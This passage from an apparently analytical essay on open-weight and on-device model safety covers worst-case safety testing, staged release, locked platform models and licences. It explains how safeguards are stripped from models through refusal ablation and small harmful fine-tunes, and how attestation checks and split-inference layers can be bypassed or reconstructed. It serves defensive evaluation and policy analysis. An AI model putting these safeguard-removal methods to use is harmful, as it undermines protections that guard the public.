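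One reader of his posts argues that attack and defence can be separated at the last step. Finding and patching a flaw is easier for a model than building a working attack, which often means chaining several flaws together with little feedback. If so, a filter could remove examples of finished attacks and leave most of what a defender needs. Moonshot's results suggest that such filtering has a modest effect when a model codes well and already knows the field. Nobody has published the same comparison for a small model filtered from the start of pretraining.

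Leaving dangerous knowledge out may be more practical for small models, since many of them are meant for narrow tasks. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why a model meant for specific public-sector tasks has to learn from everything in the world. Users of a homework app, for example, don't need its model to know how to develop exploits. But Ministral 3 is a general-purpose model, and some people who download it will want help securing their own code.

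## Testing and staging before the weights go out

After releasing the weights, the provider of an open-weight model can no longer see misuse, block it, or correct or withdraw the model. It therefore has to find faults before release. The provider of a hosted model can still withdraw an update if testing missed a fault, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Before release, the provider should know what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards, how much this adds to what people can already download, and what goes wrong in ordinary use. It also has to judge whether the benefits of release justify the remaining risk.

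### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

A determined attacker would modify an open-weight model before using it. Providers have often estimated such a model's danger by counting how often it refuses harmful requests, which doesn't account for those modifications. In a worst-case evaluation, the provider modifies the model as an attacker would and then tests it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b.

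OpenAI tested gpt-oss by acting as an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. Using its own best training methods, OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. It then trained the model to be as skilled as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but left this out of the test because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

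OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help that lets them create a known biological threat. The researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. They compared the trained model with three open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the threshold.

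| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | Level with all three |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

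gpt-oss beat the expert score on the long answers once it stopped refusing, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

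Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but making them on a live system would risk discovery.

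Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, and in the conference version of their paper (Wallace et al., 2026) they conclude that the release would do limited new harm. Both the decision and the conclusion depend on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker. It used small training sets and simple tools, and it did not try to restore the hazardous biology text it had filtered out of the pretraining data. It also focused on the larger model because that model was more capable, so the results probably overstate the danger of the laptop-sized gpt-oss-20b.

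OpenAI let outsiders review the method. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had met five of its six urgent requests and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

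### Later tests by other providers

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their open-weight models and found no sign that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed.

In 2026, the American company Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's announcement, reports that they were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release and reached similar conclusions. The announcement gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the decision to release the models was.

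Meta published a less direct assessment of Muse Glimmer, a 30B model for personal computers that it released in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* rates the model "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, based on benchmarks. Meta inferred the same rating for cybersecurity because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark, the model it was distilled from. This inference is only as reliable as the tests of Muse Spark, which would need to have covered a version without safeguards.

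### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. They estimate those capabilities by multiplying two measurements:

effective danger = share of hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests complied with

safety gap = effective danger without safeguards − effective danger with safeguards

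The knowledge questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the two shares gives only a rough estimate, because a model that can answer these questions may still be unable to help with the harmful requests.

The researchers measured the gap in Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards either by fine-tuning the model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which needs no training. For refusal ablation, they found the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce activations in that direction.

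The smallest Llama answered about 55% of the biology knowledge questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The table applies those two limits to both sizes to show how the calculation works.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective danger with safeguards | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
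| Effective danger without safeguards | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

With safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally safe. A provider that tested only the released version would miss most of the difference between them.

The calculation also makes the small model look more dangerous than it probably is. A model can score 46% on such questions by always choosing the longest answer. The 1B model scores only 9 points above that, compared with 39 points for the 405B model. Small models therefore don't have as much hazardous knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

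The same may not be true of fraud or harassment, which need little specialised knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues did not measure the gap for those harms, but their toolkit accepts other sets of questions. It already supports Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and a single server with eight graphics processors can handle models about a hundred times larger. A provider of a small model would therefore need little hardware to test, for example, how readily an altered copy writes convincing scam emails or sexual messages to children.

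### Comparing a release with what is already available

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied partly on an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People who want to cause harm can already download other models.
2. Even without its safeguards, the new model would help them no more than those models do.
3. A provider should judge a release by the harm it adds.
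4. The new release adds little or no harm, so even modest benefits justify it.

The first premise is true, but which models are available to someone depends on what they can run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher than Muse Glimmer on biology tests, but it is far too large for a laptop. A laptop model that matched Kimi K3 would let people do privately what they now need a server for, where the company running the server may notice misuse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores leave out how easy a model is to run and fine-tune. Thinking Machines did consider whether Inkling's accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

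Providers can test the second premise, though not very precisely. Some of OpenAI's scores had uncertainty ranges several points wide, so a small increase in danger could go unnoticed.

The third premise lets providers use each release to justify the next. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 70% on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 50%. If each new release scores 2 points more than the last, every provider can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth release reaches 70%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem themselves and recommend that providers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues add that providers should periodically review whether a series of releases has changed the level at which they ought to stop.

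An absolute limit would solve the problem if providers agreed on one. If only one provider stops at 70%, a competitor can still exceed that limit, and the first provider can then argue that its model adds nothing. Tse and colleagues found that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds for open-weight models. They argue that the limit should be lower than for hosted models, because more people can modify an open-weight model and its provider cannot monitor what they do with it.

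### The benefits of release

Marginal risk is only half of the decision, since withholding a model also means losing its benefits. A homework app that runs on the phone can keep pupils' messages private and work without a connection. Local models also save money, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends Muse Glimmer for document analysis and personal assistants partly for these reasons. A model locked inside a phone can also offer privacy and offline use, because both come from running the model locally.

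Other benefits require the weights themselves. The school developer can fine-tune the model for a language or curriculum that its provider ignored, and keep the same version for a school year. Independent researchers can examine how a model works and check the provider's claims. Having weights to study let them produce much of the evidence against refusal training. Thinking Machines gives the discovery behind refusal ablation as an example. Access to weights revealed this weakness, but it also let people exploit it. Defenders can adapt open models to find flaws in their own software without sending the code to another company.

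In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that providers cannot recall a downloaded model but argues that the US should still develop more open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and Hedlin argues that leaving the field to them would make the risks worse. American models could compete with them and spread better safeguards. This is a reason to fund safer open models, but it does little to show that any particular model is safe to release.

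### Whether edge models are too weak to matter

For catastrophic harms, the case for releasing a 3B model rests largely on its limited capabilities. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, such as a simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier. That seems reasonable for Ministral 3 3B today, but may not remain so for long.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models with that of earlier hosted ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore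 put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

The July estimate covers only hacking, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also cautioned that the estimate did not show whether open models would match two hosted models that had made unusually large advances in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later results against Mythos 5 suggest that open models are keeping up.

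These leading open models are far too large for a phone. For edge devices, the lag is those months plus the time it takes to fit the same ability into a much smaller model. Meta's figures suggest the difference in biology is already modest for models that run on a powerful laptop. Kimi K3 is roughly a hundred times the size of the others in the table.

| Test | Muse Glimmer, 30B | Gemma 4, 31B | Qwen3.6, 27B | Kimi K3 |
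|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |

Google's Gemma 4 is 5 to 8 points behind Kimi K3 on these tests. The tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting, and a smaller model may fall further behind on long tasks. The laptop models are about ten times the size of Ministral 3 3B, and these figures don't show how soon a phone model could match them.

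The cost of using capable models has fallen too. AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved every time, the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the long network attack, so its lower price does not fully make up for its weaker skills.

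Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. A provider therefore can't rely on last year's finding that models of a certain size are harmless. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, the training method or the model's ability to use tools changes substantially.

### Releasing in stages

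Laboratory tests cover only the harms that somebody thought to look for. In a staged release, the provider widens access in steps and looks for problems at each step. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes deciding how open each model should be based on its demonstrated safety and the circumstances of its use.

| Stage | What the provider can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen testers use the hosted model | Dangerous skills, and flaws that defenders can fix early | Everything |
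| Approved customers fine-tune it on the provider's servers | How further training changes its behaviour | It can close accounts and delete the altered versions |
| The public uses the hosted model | Faults and misuse in ordinary use | It can correct or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Approved researchers receive the weights | Weaknesses that show only inside the model | Little, since any recipient can copy the file |
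| Anyone can download the weights | Whatever people choose to report | Nothing in existing copies |

A provider can stop at any of these stages. Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small but held back its weights for testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards while selected security partners had early access. Z.ai then published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms.

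Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says the delay is the first he knows of that a Chinese lab has publicly justified on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues present the delay as a good example of staging, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework.

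Early access helps defenders only if they have time to fix what they find. Two weeks seems short for hundreds of projects, many probably run by volunteers. Users then have to install the fixes. A longer delay would help more, but it would also keep the model from everyone else, including defenders outside the chosen group.

Monitored access reveals little about people who plan to misuse the weights later. A fraudster who expects a free download in two weeks has no reason to reveal himself on a service that can identify him. Ordinary users of a hosted model also can't edit its weights, so the provider can't learn from their behaviour what happens when somebody does. Hosted fine-tuning is a closer test, but the provider can reject the training data that an attacker would use. Staging therefore works best for finding accidental faults, and the provider still needs a worst-case evaluation to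 estimate the risk of deliberate misuse.

Sharing the weights with approved researchers also risks a leak. In a hypothetical group of 200 recipients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Before sending out the first copy, a provider should therefore finish any tests that could lead it to cancel the release.

For a phone model, the provider should put the 4-bit version on its servers during the trial, because most people will use that version and quantization can change how often the model refuses. The school developer could connect a test version of her app to it and report unsuitable answers while the provider can still correct them for everyone. Hobbyists could try fine-tuning it on their own chat logs, which would show how quickly ordinary use weakens its refusals.

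## Models that run on the device but stay locked

Apple and Google each build a model into the phone's operating system. The operating system checks what apps send to the model and prevents them from changing it. Google (2026) reported that over 140 million devices have Gemini Nano, Android's built-in model.

Apple and Google train their own locked models and own the platforms that run them. Mistral doesn't make phones, so it would need a phone maker's cooperation to lock a model this way, and the phone maker would gain most of the control.

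### How an app reaches the model

Suppose the school developer builds her homework app on Apple's model instead of Ministral 3. The two are about the same size, since Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) gives a figure of around 3 billion parameters. Her app doesn't include a model. It uses the one already on the phone, in five steps:

1. The app asks the system whether the model is available. It may not be, because the phone or region doesn't support it or because the model is still downloading.
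2. The app opens a session and supplies standing instructions, for example to act as a patient tutor for 12-year-olds. Apple trained the model to follow these instructions over anything the user types.
3. The app sends the pupil's message. Apple's guardrails, which are safety checks outside the chat model, examine the instructions and the message.
4. The model writes a response, and the guardrails check that too.
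5. The app receives either the text or an error, and the developer decides what to show the pupil.

On Android, apps access Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. According to Google's *Get started with Prompt API*, the app checks whether the model is on the phone, downloads it if necessary, and sends a prompt of under 4,000 tokens. Google advises against uses that need more than 256 tokens of output, so a tutoring app would have to keep its explanations short.

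AICore also limits how much an app can use the model. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes a quota for each app, and only the app on screen may send requests. Someone trying to write fraudulent emails in bulk would run into both limits, which don't apply to a downloaded copy of Ministral 3.

### Guardrails that an app cannot remove

Apple's guardrails seem harder to remove than a classifier shipped beside an open-weight model. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes asking Apple's model to pick out the time in "Go to gym at 7PM". The system returned a safety error because it couldn't find one of the guardrails' files. This suggests the system blocks a request when it can't complete the safety check, so deleting the safety files would disable the model.

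Apple lets apps relax some of the checks through a permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news, where the source text may be unpleasant. An Apple employee explains in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the setting turns the guardrails off, but that the model may still refuse. The setting applies only to plain text output. When an app asks for structured output, such as a form with named fields, the default guardrails stay on. The developer of a snooker app reports in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that these guardrails blocked a question about the player Judd Trump, although the permissive setting allowed the same question when the app asked for plain text.

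Other developers complained of similar false alarms while Apple was testing iOS 26. One wrote that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts for a camping assistant, including questions about purifying water. Another found that the model would name the capital of Gondor but not the capital of France, until a later test version fixed the problem. These complaints come from people who had trouble, so they don't show how often the guardrails are wrong. Apple revised the guardrails in February 2026 to block harmless content less often, according to its *Foundation Models updates*. These developers had to wait for Apple to make that change, whereas a developer using Shieldstral could have raised the threshold herself.

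It is less clear how much Gemini Nano's checks cover. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes safety filters in AICore for both input and output, but Capawesome, which publishes a plug-in for the same interface, warns developers that the output is "not moderated". The filters may catch only the worst material. Google makes developers solely responsible for their apps' safety, so the school developer should test the model with her own pupils' questions, whichever platform she uses.

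### Updates and removal

Apple delivers new models with system updates. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far, for systems 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. Everyone who installs an update gets the new model in every app that uses it. An Apple engineer confirms in *For Model Control & Metadata* that an app can't keep the old one. By contrast, AICore itself handles updates to Gemini Nano.

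Google's Chrome browser also includes Gemini Nano on computers, and can remove the model as well as update it. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, the browser deletes the model when disk space runs low, when an employer's policy disables it, or when the computer hasn't met other conditions, such as recent use, for 30 days. Chrome can also download the model without the user's agreement. The news site Android Authority reports that some people were annoyed in spring 2026 when Chrome began automatically downloading a file of several gigabytes, though they can turn the feature off.

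An automatic update can fix a fault on millions of devices or introduce one. In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, a developer describes a health app that summarised users' glucose and menstrual data. The app had worked since early 2026, but after an update to a test version of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt. The permissive setting didn't help, because the refusals came from the model itself. Testing gave Apple a chance to correct this before the general release. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer reports that an app already in use began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5, although its code hadn't changed. With an open-weight model, both developers could have kept using the old file.

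### Attestation and encrypted weights

These controls depend on the phone running the operating system its maker approved. Owners of many Android phones can replace that system by unlocking the bootloader, the program that starts it. A modified system could let the owner skip the safety checks or copy the model out of memory. Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) reports that Google withholds Gemini Nano from phones with unlocked bootloaders.

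To withhold a model from modified devices, a provider needs a way to recognise them. Attestation is a method by which a device proves what software it is running. A typical version has four steps:

1. As the device starts, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and a secure chip records the fingerprints.
2. A server sends the device a random number, so that the device can't reuse an old reply.
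3. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

An earlier report by Android Authority linked missing AI features on phones with unlocked bootloaders to a failed server-side integrity check. Some owners got a few features working by making their phones identify themselves as a Pixel 9, but relocking the bootloader was the only reliable fix. A check that relies on what the operating system reports about itself is easier to bypass than one that relies on a signature from the chip.

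Attestation can also protect the weights file. The provider encrypts the file and sends the key only to a device that passes the check, in a form that only that device's chip can use. A copy on any other device is useless. The hobbyist couldn't fine-tune such a model, and the fraudster couldn't strip out its refusals. Either could still misuse it through an approved app, because attestation confirms which software is running, not what the user intends.

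The device has to decrypt the weights to use them, and it uses nearly all of them for every token. For the smallest Ministral 3 at 4 bits, the protected part of memory would need to hold about 1.9 GB, and the processor that runs the model would need protection too. Many phones reserve their secure hardware for much smaller secrets, such as payment keys. Decrypting the file once when the model loads should have little effect on speed, and the model can work offline once the device has the key. The main cost is the hardware, which Casper and colleagues warn could be prohibitive for developers with fewer resources.

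A lock on the weights also has to hold on every device. If a model were on 140 million devices and each owner had a 1 in 10 million chance of extracting the weights, 14 owners would be expected to succeed, and a single upload would be enough to spread the model.

Some locked models have weaker protection than this. 9to5Google (2026) found Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano in a 4 GB file called weights.bin on the user's disk. The owner of a computer can normally copy any file on it, so unless the file is encrypted, little besides its format and licence prevents its use elsewhere. Apple supplied its model's files to outside developers. Its *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that members of its developer programme could download after accepting the terms and use to run the model on a Mac or Linux machine. Apple therefore relied partly on a contract to keep the model locked.

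### Keeping some layers on a server

A provider can also withhold part of the model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In split inference, the phone runs some layers and a server runs the rest. The phone might run the first few layers, send the resulting numbers to the server, and use what comes back to finish the calculation and pick the next token. The process then repeats for every token of the answer:

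time for an answer = number of tokens × (phone time + server time + network delay)

With split inference, a network delay of 50 milliseconds per token would add 10 seconds to a 200-token answer. A fully hosted model avoids most of this delay because the phone sends the question once and the server then streams the answer. Split inference can therefore be slower than a hosted model, and it doesn't work offline.

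In return, the provider gets back most of its control. It can refuse requests from an account, correct the layers on the server, or switch those layers off to end the model's use everywhere. The server receives lists of numbers instead of the pupil's words, but it might still be able to screen requests. Cao and colleagues built probes that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by such numbers alone. Casper and colleagues find that research on splitting mainly tries to fit large models onto small devices or to hide users' inputs from the developer, and the better an input is hidden, the less the provider can monitor.

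The private layers may not stay private. The phone's owner can record what goes to the server and what comes back, and train substitute layers g to minimise:

average of |g(x) − y|²

Here x is the list of numbers sent and y is the list returned. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each would give 200,000 pairs to train on. The owner could also distil a separate model from the answers. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small private parts of small models. Nobody yet knows how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model, or the hidden share of it, grows. A provider can make reconstruction harder by keeping more layers on the server, up to hosting the whole model, but it then does more of the computing itself.

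### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(a) is the encrypted form of a, the computer can combine encrypted numbers so that:

E(a) ⊕ E(b) decrypts to a + b

E(a) ⊗ E(b) decrypts to a × b

Suppose part of a model has the weights 3 and 2, and the inputs are 4 and 5, so the result is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. A phone that has only the encrypted weights and inputs can calculate an encrypted 22 without decrypting any of these numbers. Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a phone could run a whole model this way, with approximations for the other operations.

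In the version Casper and colleagues consider, the provider publishes an encrypted model, and only the provider can encrypt inputs for it. Every prompt therefore has to go through the provider, which can read it, refuse it, or stop serving the model. The output is also encrypted, so the provider has to decrypt it for the phone. The holder can copy the file but can't use it without the provider or fine-tune it to remove refusals.

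The obstacle is speed. Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones, and each multiplication adds noise that the software must periodically clear with a slow extra step. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. The smallest Ministral 3 has about 3 billion.

The methods differ in what they would give a provider and in who could get round them.

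| Method | What the provider can enforce | Who could get round it | Speed, hardware and offline use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform model | Built-in checks, updates and removal | Someone who can modify the operating system | Full local speed on supported devices; works offline |
| Attestation with encrypted weights | No use on modified devices or from copied files | Someone who can break the secure hardware | Needs protected memory for the whole model; works offline once the key arrives |
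| Split inference | Blocking, correction and withdrawal | Someone who can reconstruct or imitate the private layers | A network delay for every token; no offline use |
| Homomorphic encryption | All four powers | Someone who can imitate the model from its answers | Far too slow for a 3B model; no offline use |

### A locked phone that stays offline for a year

Suppose a pupil takes an Android phone with a locked model to a place with no internet connection. A week later, researchers find a prompt that gets past the model's guardrails and makes it write sexual messages to children. The platform owner has a fix within days, but the phone can't receive it until it reconnects a year later.

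The platform owner can't see whether anyone uses the wording on that phone. If the phone uses AICore, Google won't find out later either, even if the phone were online, because AICore keeps no record of prompts or responses. Apple similarly asks developers to report safety problems, so both companies depend partly on other people to tell them about a flaw.

Google's documentation states that the features work the same without a reliable connection, so the guardrails on the phone keep blocking whatever they blocked before it went offline. They don't block new wording that the existing rules don't cover, and nobody can add a rule for it while the phone is offline.

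An offline phone can't receive a correction until it reconnects. Even then, an iPhone gets a new model only when its owner installs the system update. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* therefore tells developers to support both old and new models. It also suggests that apps fetch their instructions from the developer's server and store them for offline use. The school developer could send a temporary fix this way before Apple issues its own, but only to phones that connect at least once.

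Withdrawal is possible during the year only if the platform owner prepared for it. For example, it could issue a key that expires after 30 days unless the phone passes a new check. The phone would need a secure clock, because otherwise the user could keep the key alive by setting the date back. Chrome deletes Gemini Nano after 30 days without use, which shows that a time limit is practical, although Google doesn't present this rule as a safety measure.

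Any expiry period for a key trades offline access against the provider's ability to withdraw a flawed model. With a 30-day key, a flawed model can keep running for up to 30 days after the provider withdraws it, and a pupil without a connection loses the tutor after 30 days at most. A one-year key would suit the pupil but leave the flaw in place for up to a year. For a homework app, I think continued access matters more, since a pupil who is offline is unlikely to hear of the wording. A model that could help with something much more dangerous would justify a shorter limit.

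Somebody who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep the phone offline. Without an expiring key, they can use the old version for as long as the phone works. So even on a locked phone, correcting or withdrawing a model works much better when users aren't trying to avoid it. When the phone reconnects, AICore can replace the model without the pupil or the school developer having to do anything, unlike with a downloaded copy of Ministral 3.

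### What the holder gives up

A platform model gives the school developer guardrails without her having to fit a second model into the phone's memory, and her pupils get corrections even if she has stopped maintaining the app. Careless deployers benefit most, because the protection doesn't depend on their remembering to add it.

But she can no longer adapt the model itself. Apple used to let developers train adapters, small sets of added weights that took up about 160 MB each. A developer had to train a new adapter for each version of the model and ask Apple for permission to use it in a released app. In June 2026 an Apple employee replied to a question in *Adapter Training Toolkit* that the company would stop supporting adapters, starting with version 27 of its systems. A developer who had trained one for a particular curriculum would have to rely on written instructions or move to another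 model. The hobbyist is even more restricted, since he would lose Gemini Nano altogether if he unlocked his phone to experiment with it.

Outside researchers can prompt a locked model and study its answers, but they can't examine its activations or test what it would do without its refusals. These limits may also make flaws harder for attackers to find, but they leave the public more reliant on what Apple and Google choose to report.

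The user also loses independence from the platform's owner, who can change or delete the model and decides which devices may run it. This matters little to someone who only wants emails summarised, but more to a clinic that has carefully tested one version and needs it to behave the same way next year.

A locked model is not an open-weight model, even if it runs entirely on the user's phone, because the user can't run it independently or change it. The same is true of models protected by hardware locking, split inference or homomorphic encryption, which Casper and colleagues discuss as possible steps in a staged release.

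The safeguards on a locked model also apply only to that model. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) describe Google's open Gemma 4 models as the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, the version on the latest Pixel phones. A fraudster who wants to avoid Gemini Nano's limits can download a small Gemma 4 model and run it without AICore. According to Apple's *Foundation Models*, an app on an Apple device can run an open-source model through the same programming framework as Apple's own. The locked model's guardrails protect pupils whose school developer chose it, but they do little to stop someone who can choose another.

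## Licences, hosting sites and tracing copies

People usually download open-weight models from a hosting site, under a licence. The licence lets the provider bring a claim against someone who breaks it, and the hosting site can stop offering the model to new users. Neither measure changes copies people already have, and both depend on someone recognising the model after others have altered and renamed it.

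### Two kinds of licence

Ministral 3's Apache 2.0 licence sets no rules on use. A fraudster who uses the model to write scam emails breaks the criminal law but not Mistral's licence.

Meta's Llama 3.2 models, some of which are small enough to run on a phone, come with much stricter terms. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires people who download them to follow an acceptable-use policy.

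| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.2 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | A long list, including fraud, harassment, malicious code and child exploitation |
| Removing safeguards | Allowed | Forbidden if intentional |
| Passing on a copy | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama", start a derived model's name with "Llama" |
| Very large companies | No special terms | Those with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
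| Ending the licence | The provider can't end it over how somebody uses the model | Meta may end it for any breach, and the holder must then delete the model |

Meta's rule on safeguards covers only people who remove them on purpose, so a hobbyist who weakens a model's refusals by accident doesn't break it. Read literally, the rule does cover a researcher who strips out refusals to study them. Casper and colleagues complain that some major providers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith safety testers alone, and that some use legal terms against them. Researchers have more reason to worry about such a clause than anonymous fraudsters do, because they publish under their own names.

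*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose licences have no rules on use account for a falling share of Hugging Face downloads, and that models with acceptable-use policies have mostly replaced them. But noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the licence of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models for hacking, as close to the very permissive MIT licence, apart from one clause that applies above 10 billion dollars.

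### What a provider can do about a breach

If someone uses Llama 3.2 for fraud, Meta can end the licence, and the fraudster must then delete the model, but Meta can't check whether he has. To make him delete it, Meta would have to find out about the misuse, identify him, show that his model is a version of Llama 3.2, and sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction. If he lives elsewhere, Meta would also need a court there to act on the judgment. Meta might struggle to prove that it lost money, because it gives the model away, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

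A provider's contract claim gets weaker as copies pass from one person to the next. Anyone who shares Llama 3.2 has to include the agreement, and under Meta's terms, using the model counts as accepting them. But if an uploader leaves the agreement out, the next person may never see the terms, and a court might not hold them to a contract they didn't know about.

The school developer is much easier to reach, and she would probably remove a feature if Meta's lawyers wrote to her. But the agreement doesn't require her to install newer versions, so Meta can't use it to correct a faulty model in her app.

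A provider can also complain to the site that hosts a copy. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices for uploads that allegedly infringe the complainant's intellectual property, and it publishes the notices it receives. If the uploader objects, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. This is much cheaper than starting with a lawsuit, and the provider doesn't need to know who the uploader is. Mistral could request a takedown if someone removed its notices from a copy of Ministral 3, but Apache 2.0 gives it no grounds to complain about a copy just because the model no longer refuses requests.

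### Hugging Face's rules and what it hosts

Distribution of open models is highly concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (2026) calls Hugging Face their primary destination and counts over 3 billion downloads from the site, across about 1,500 prominent language models, between November 2023 and March 2026. In September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) says the site has more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies.

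Hugging Face applies its own content policy whatever licence a model carries. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that others could use their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, moderators acting on a report can ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, remove it, or close the account.

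Hugging Face encourages users and uploaders to settle disputes together and intervenes only when necessary, according to its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). Anyone can report a model, and the company's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion.

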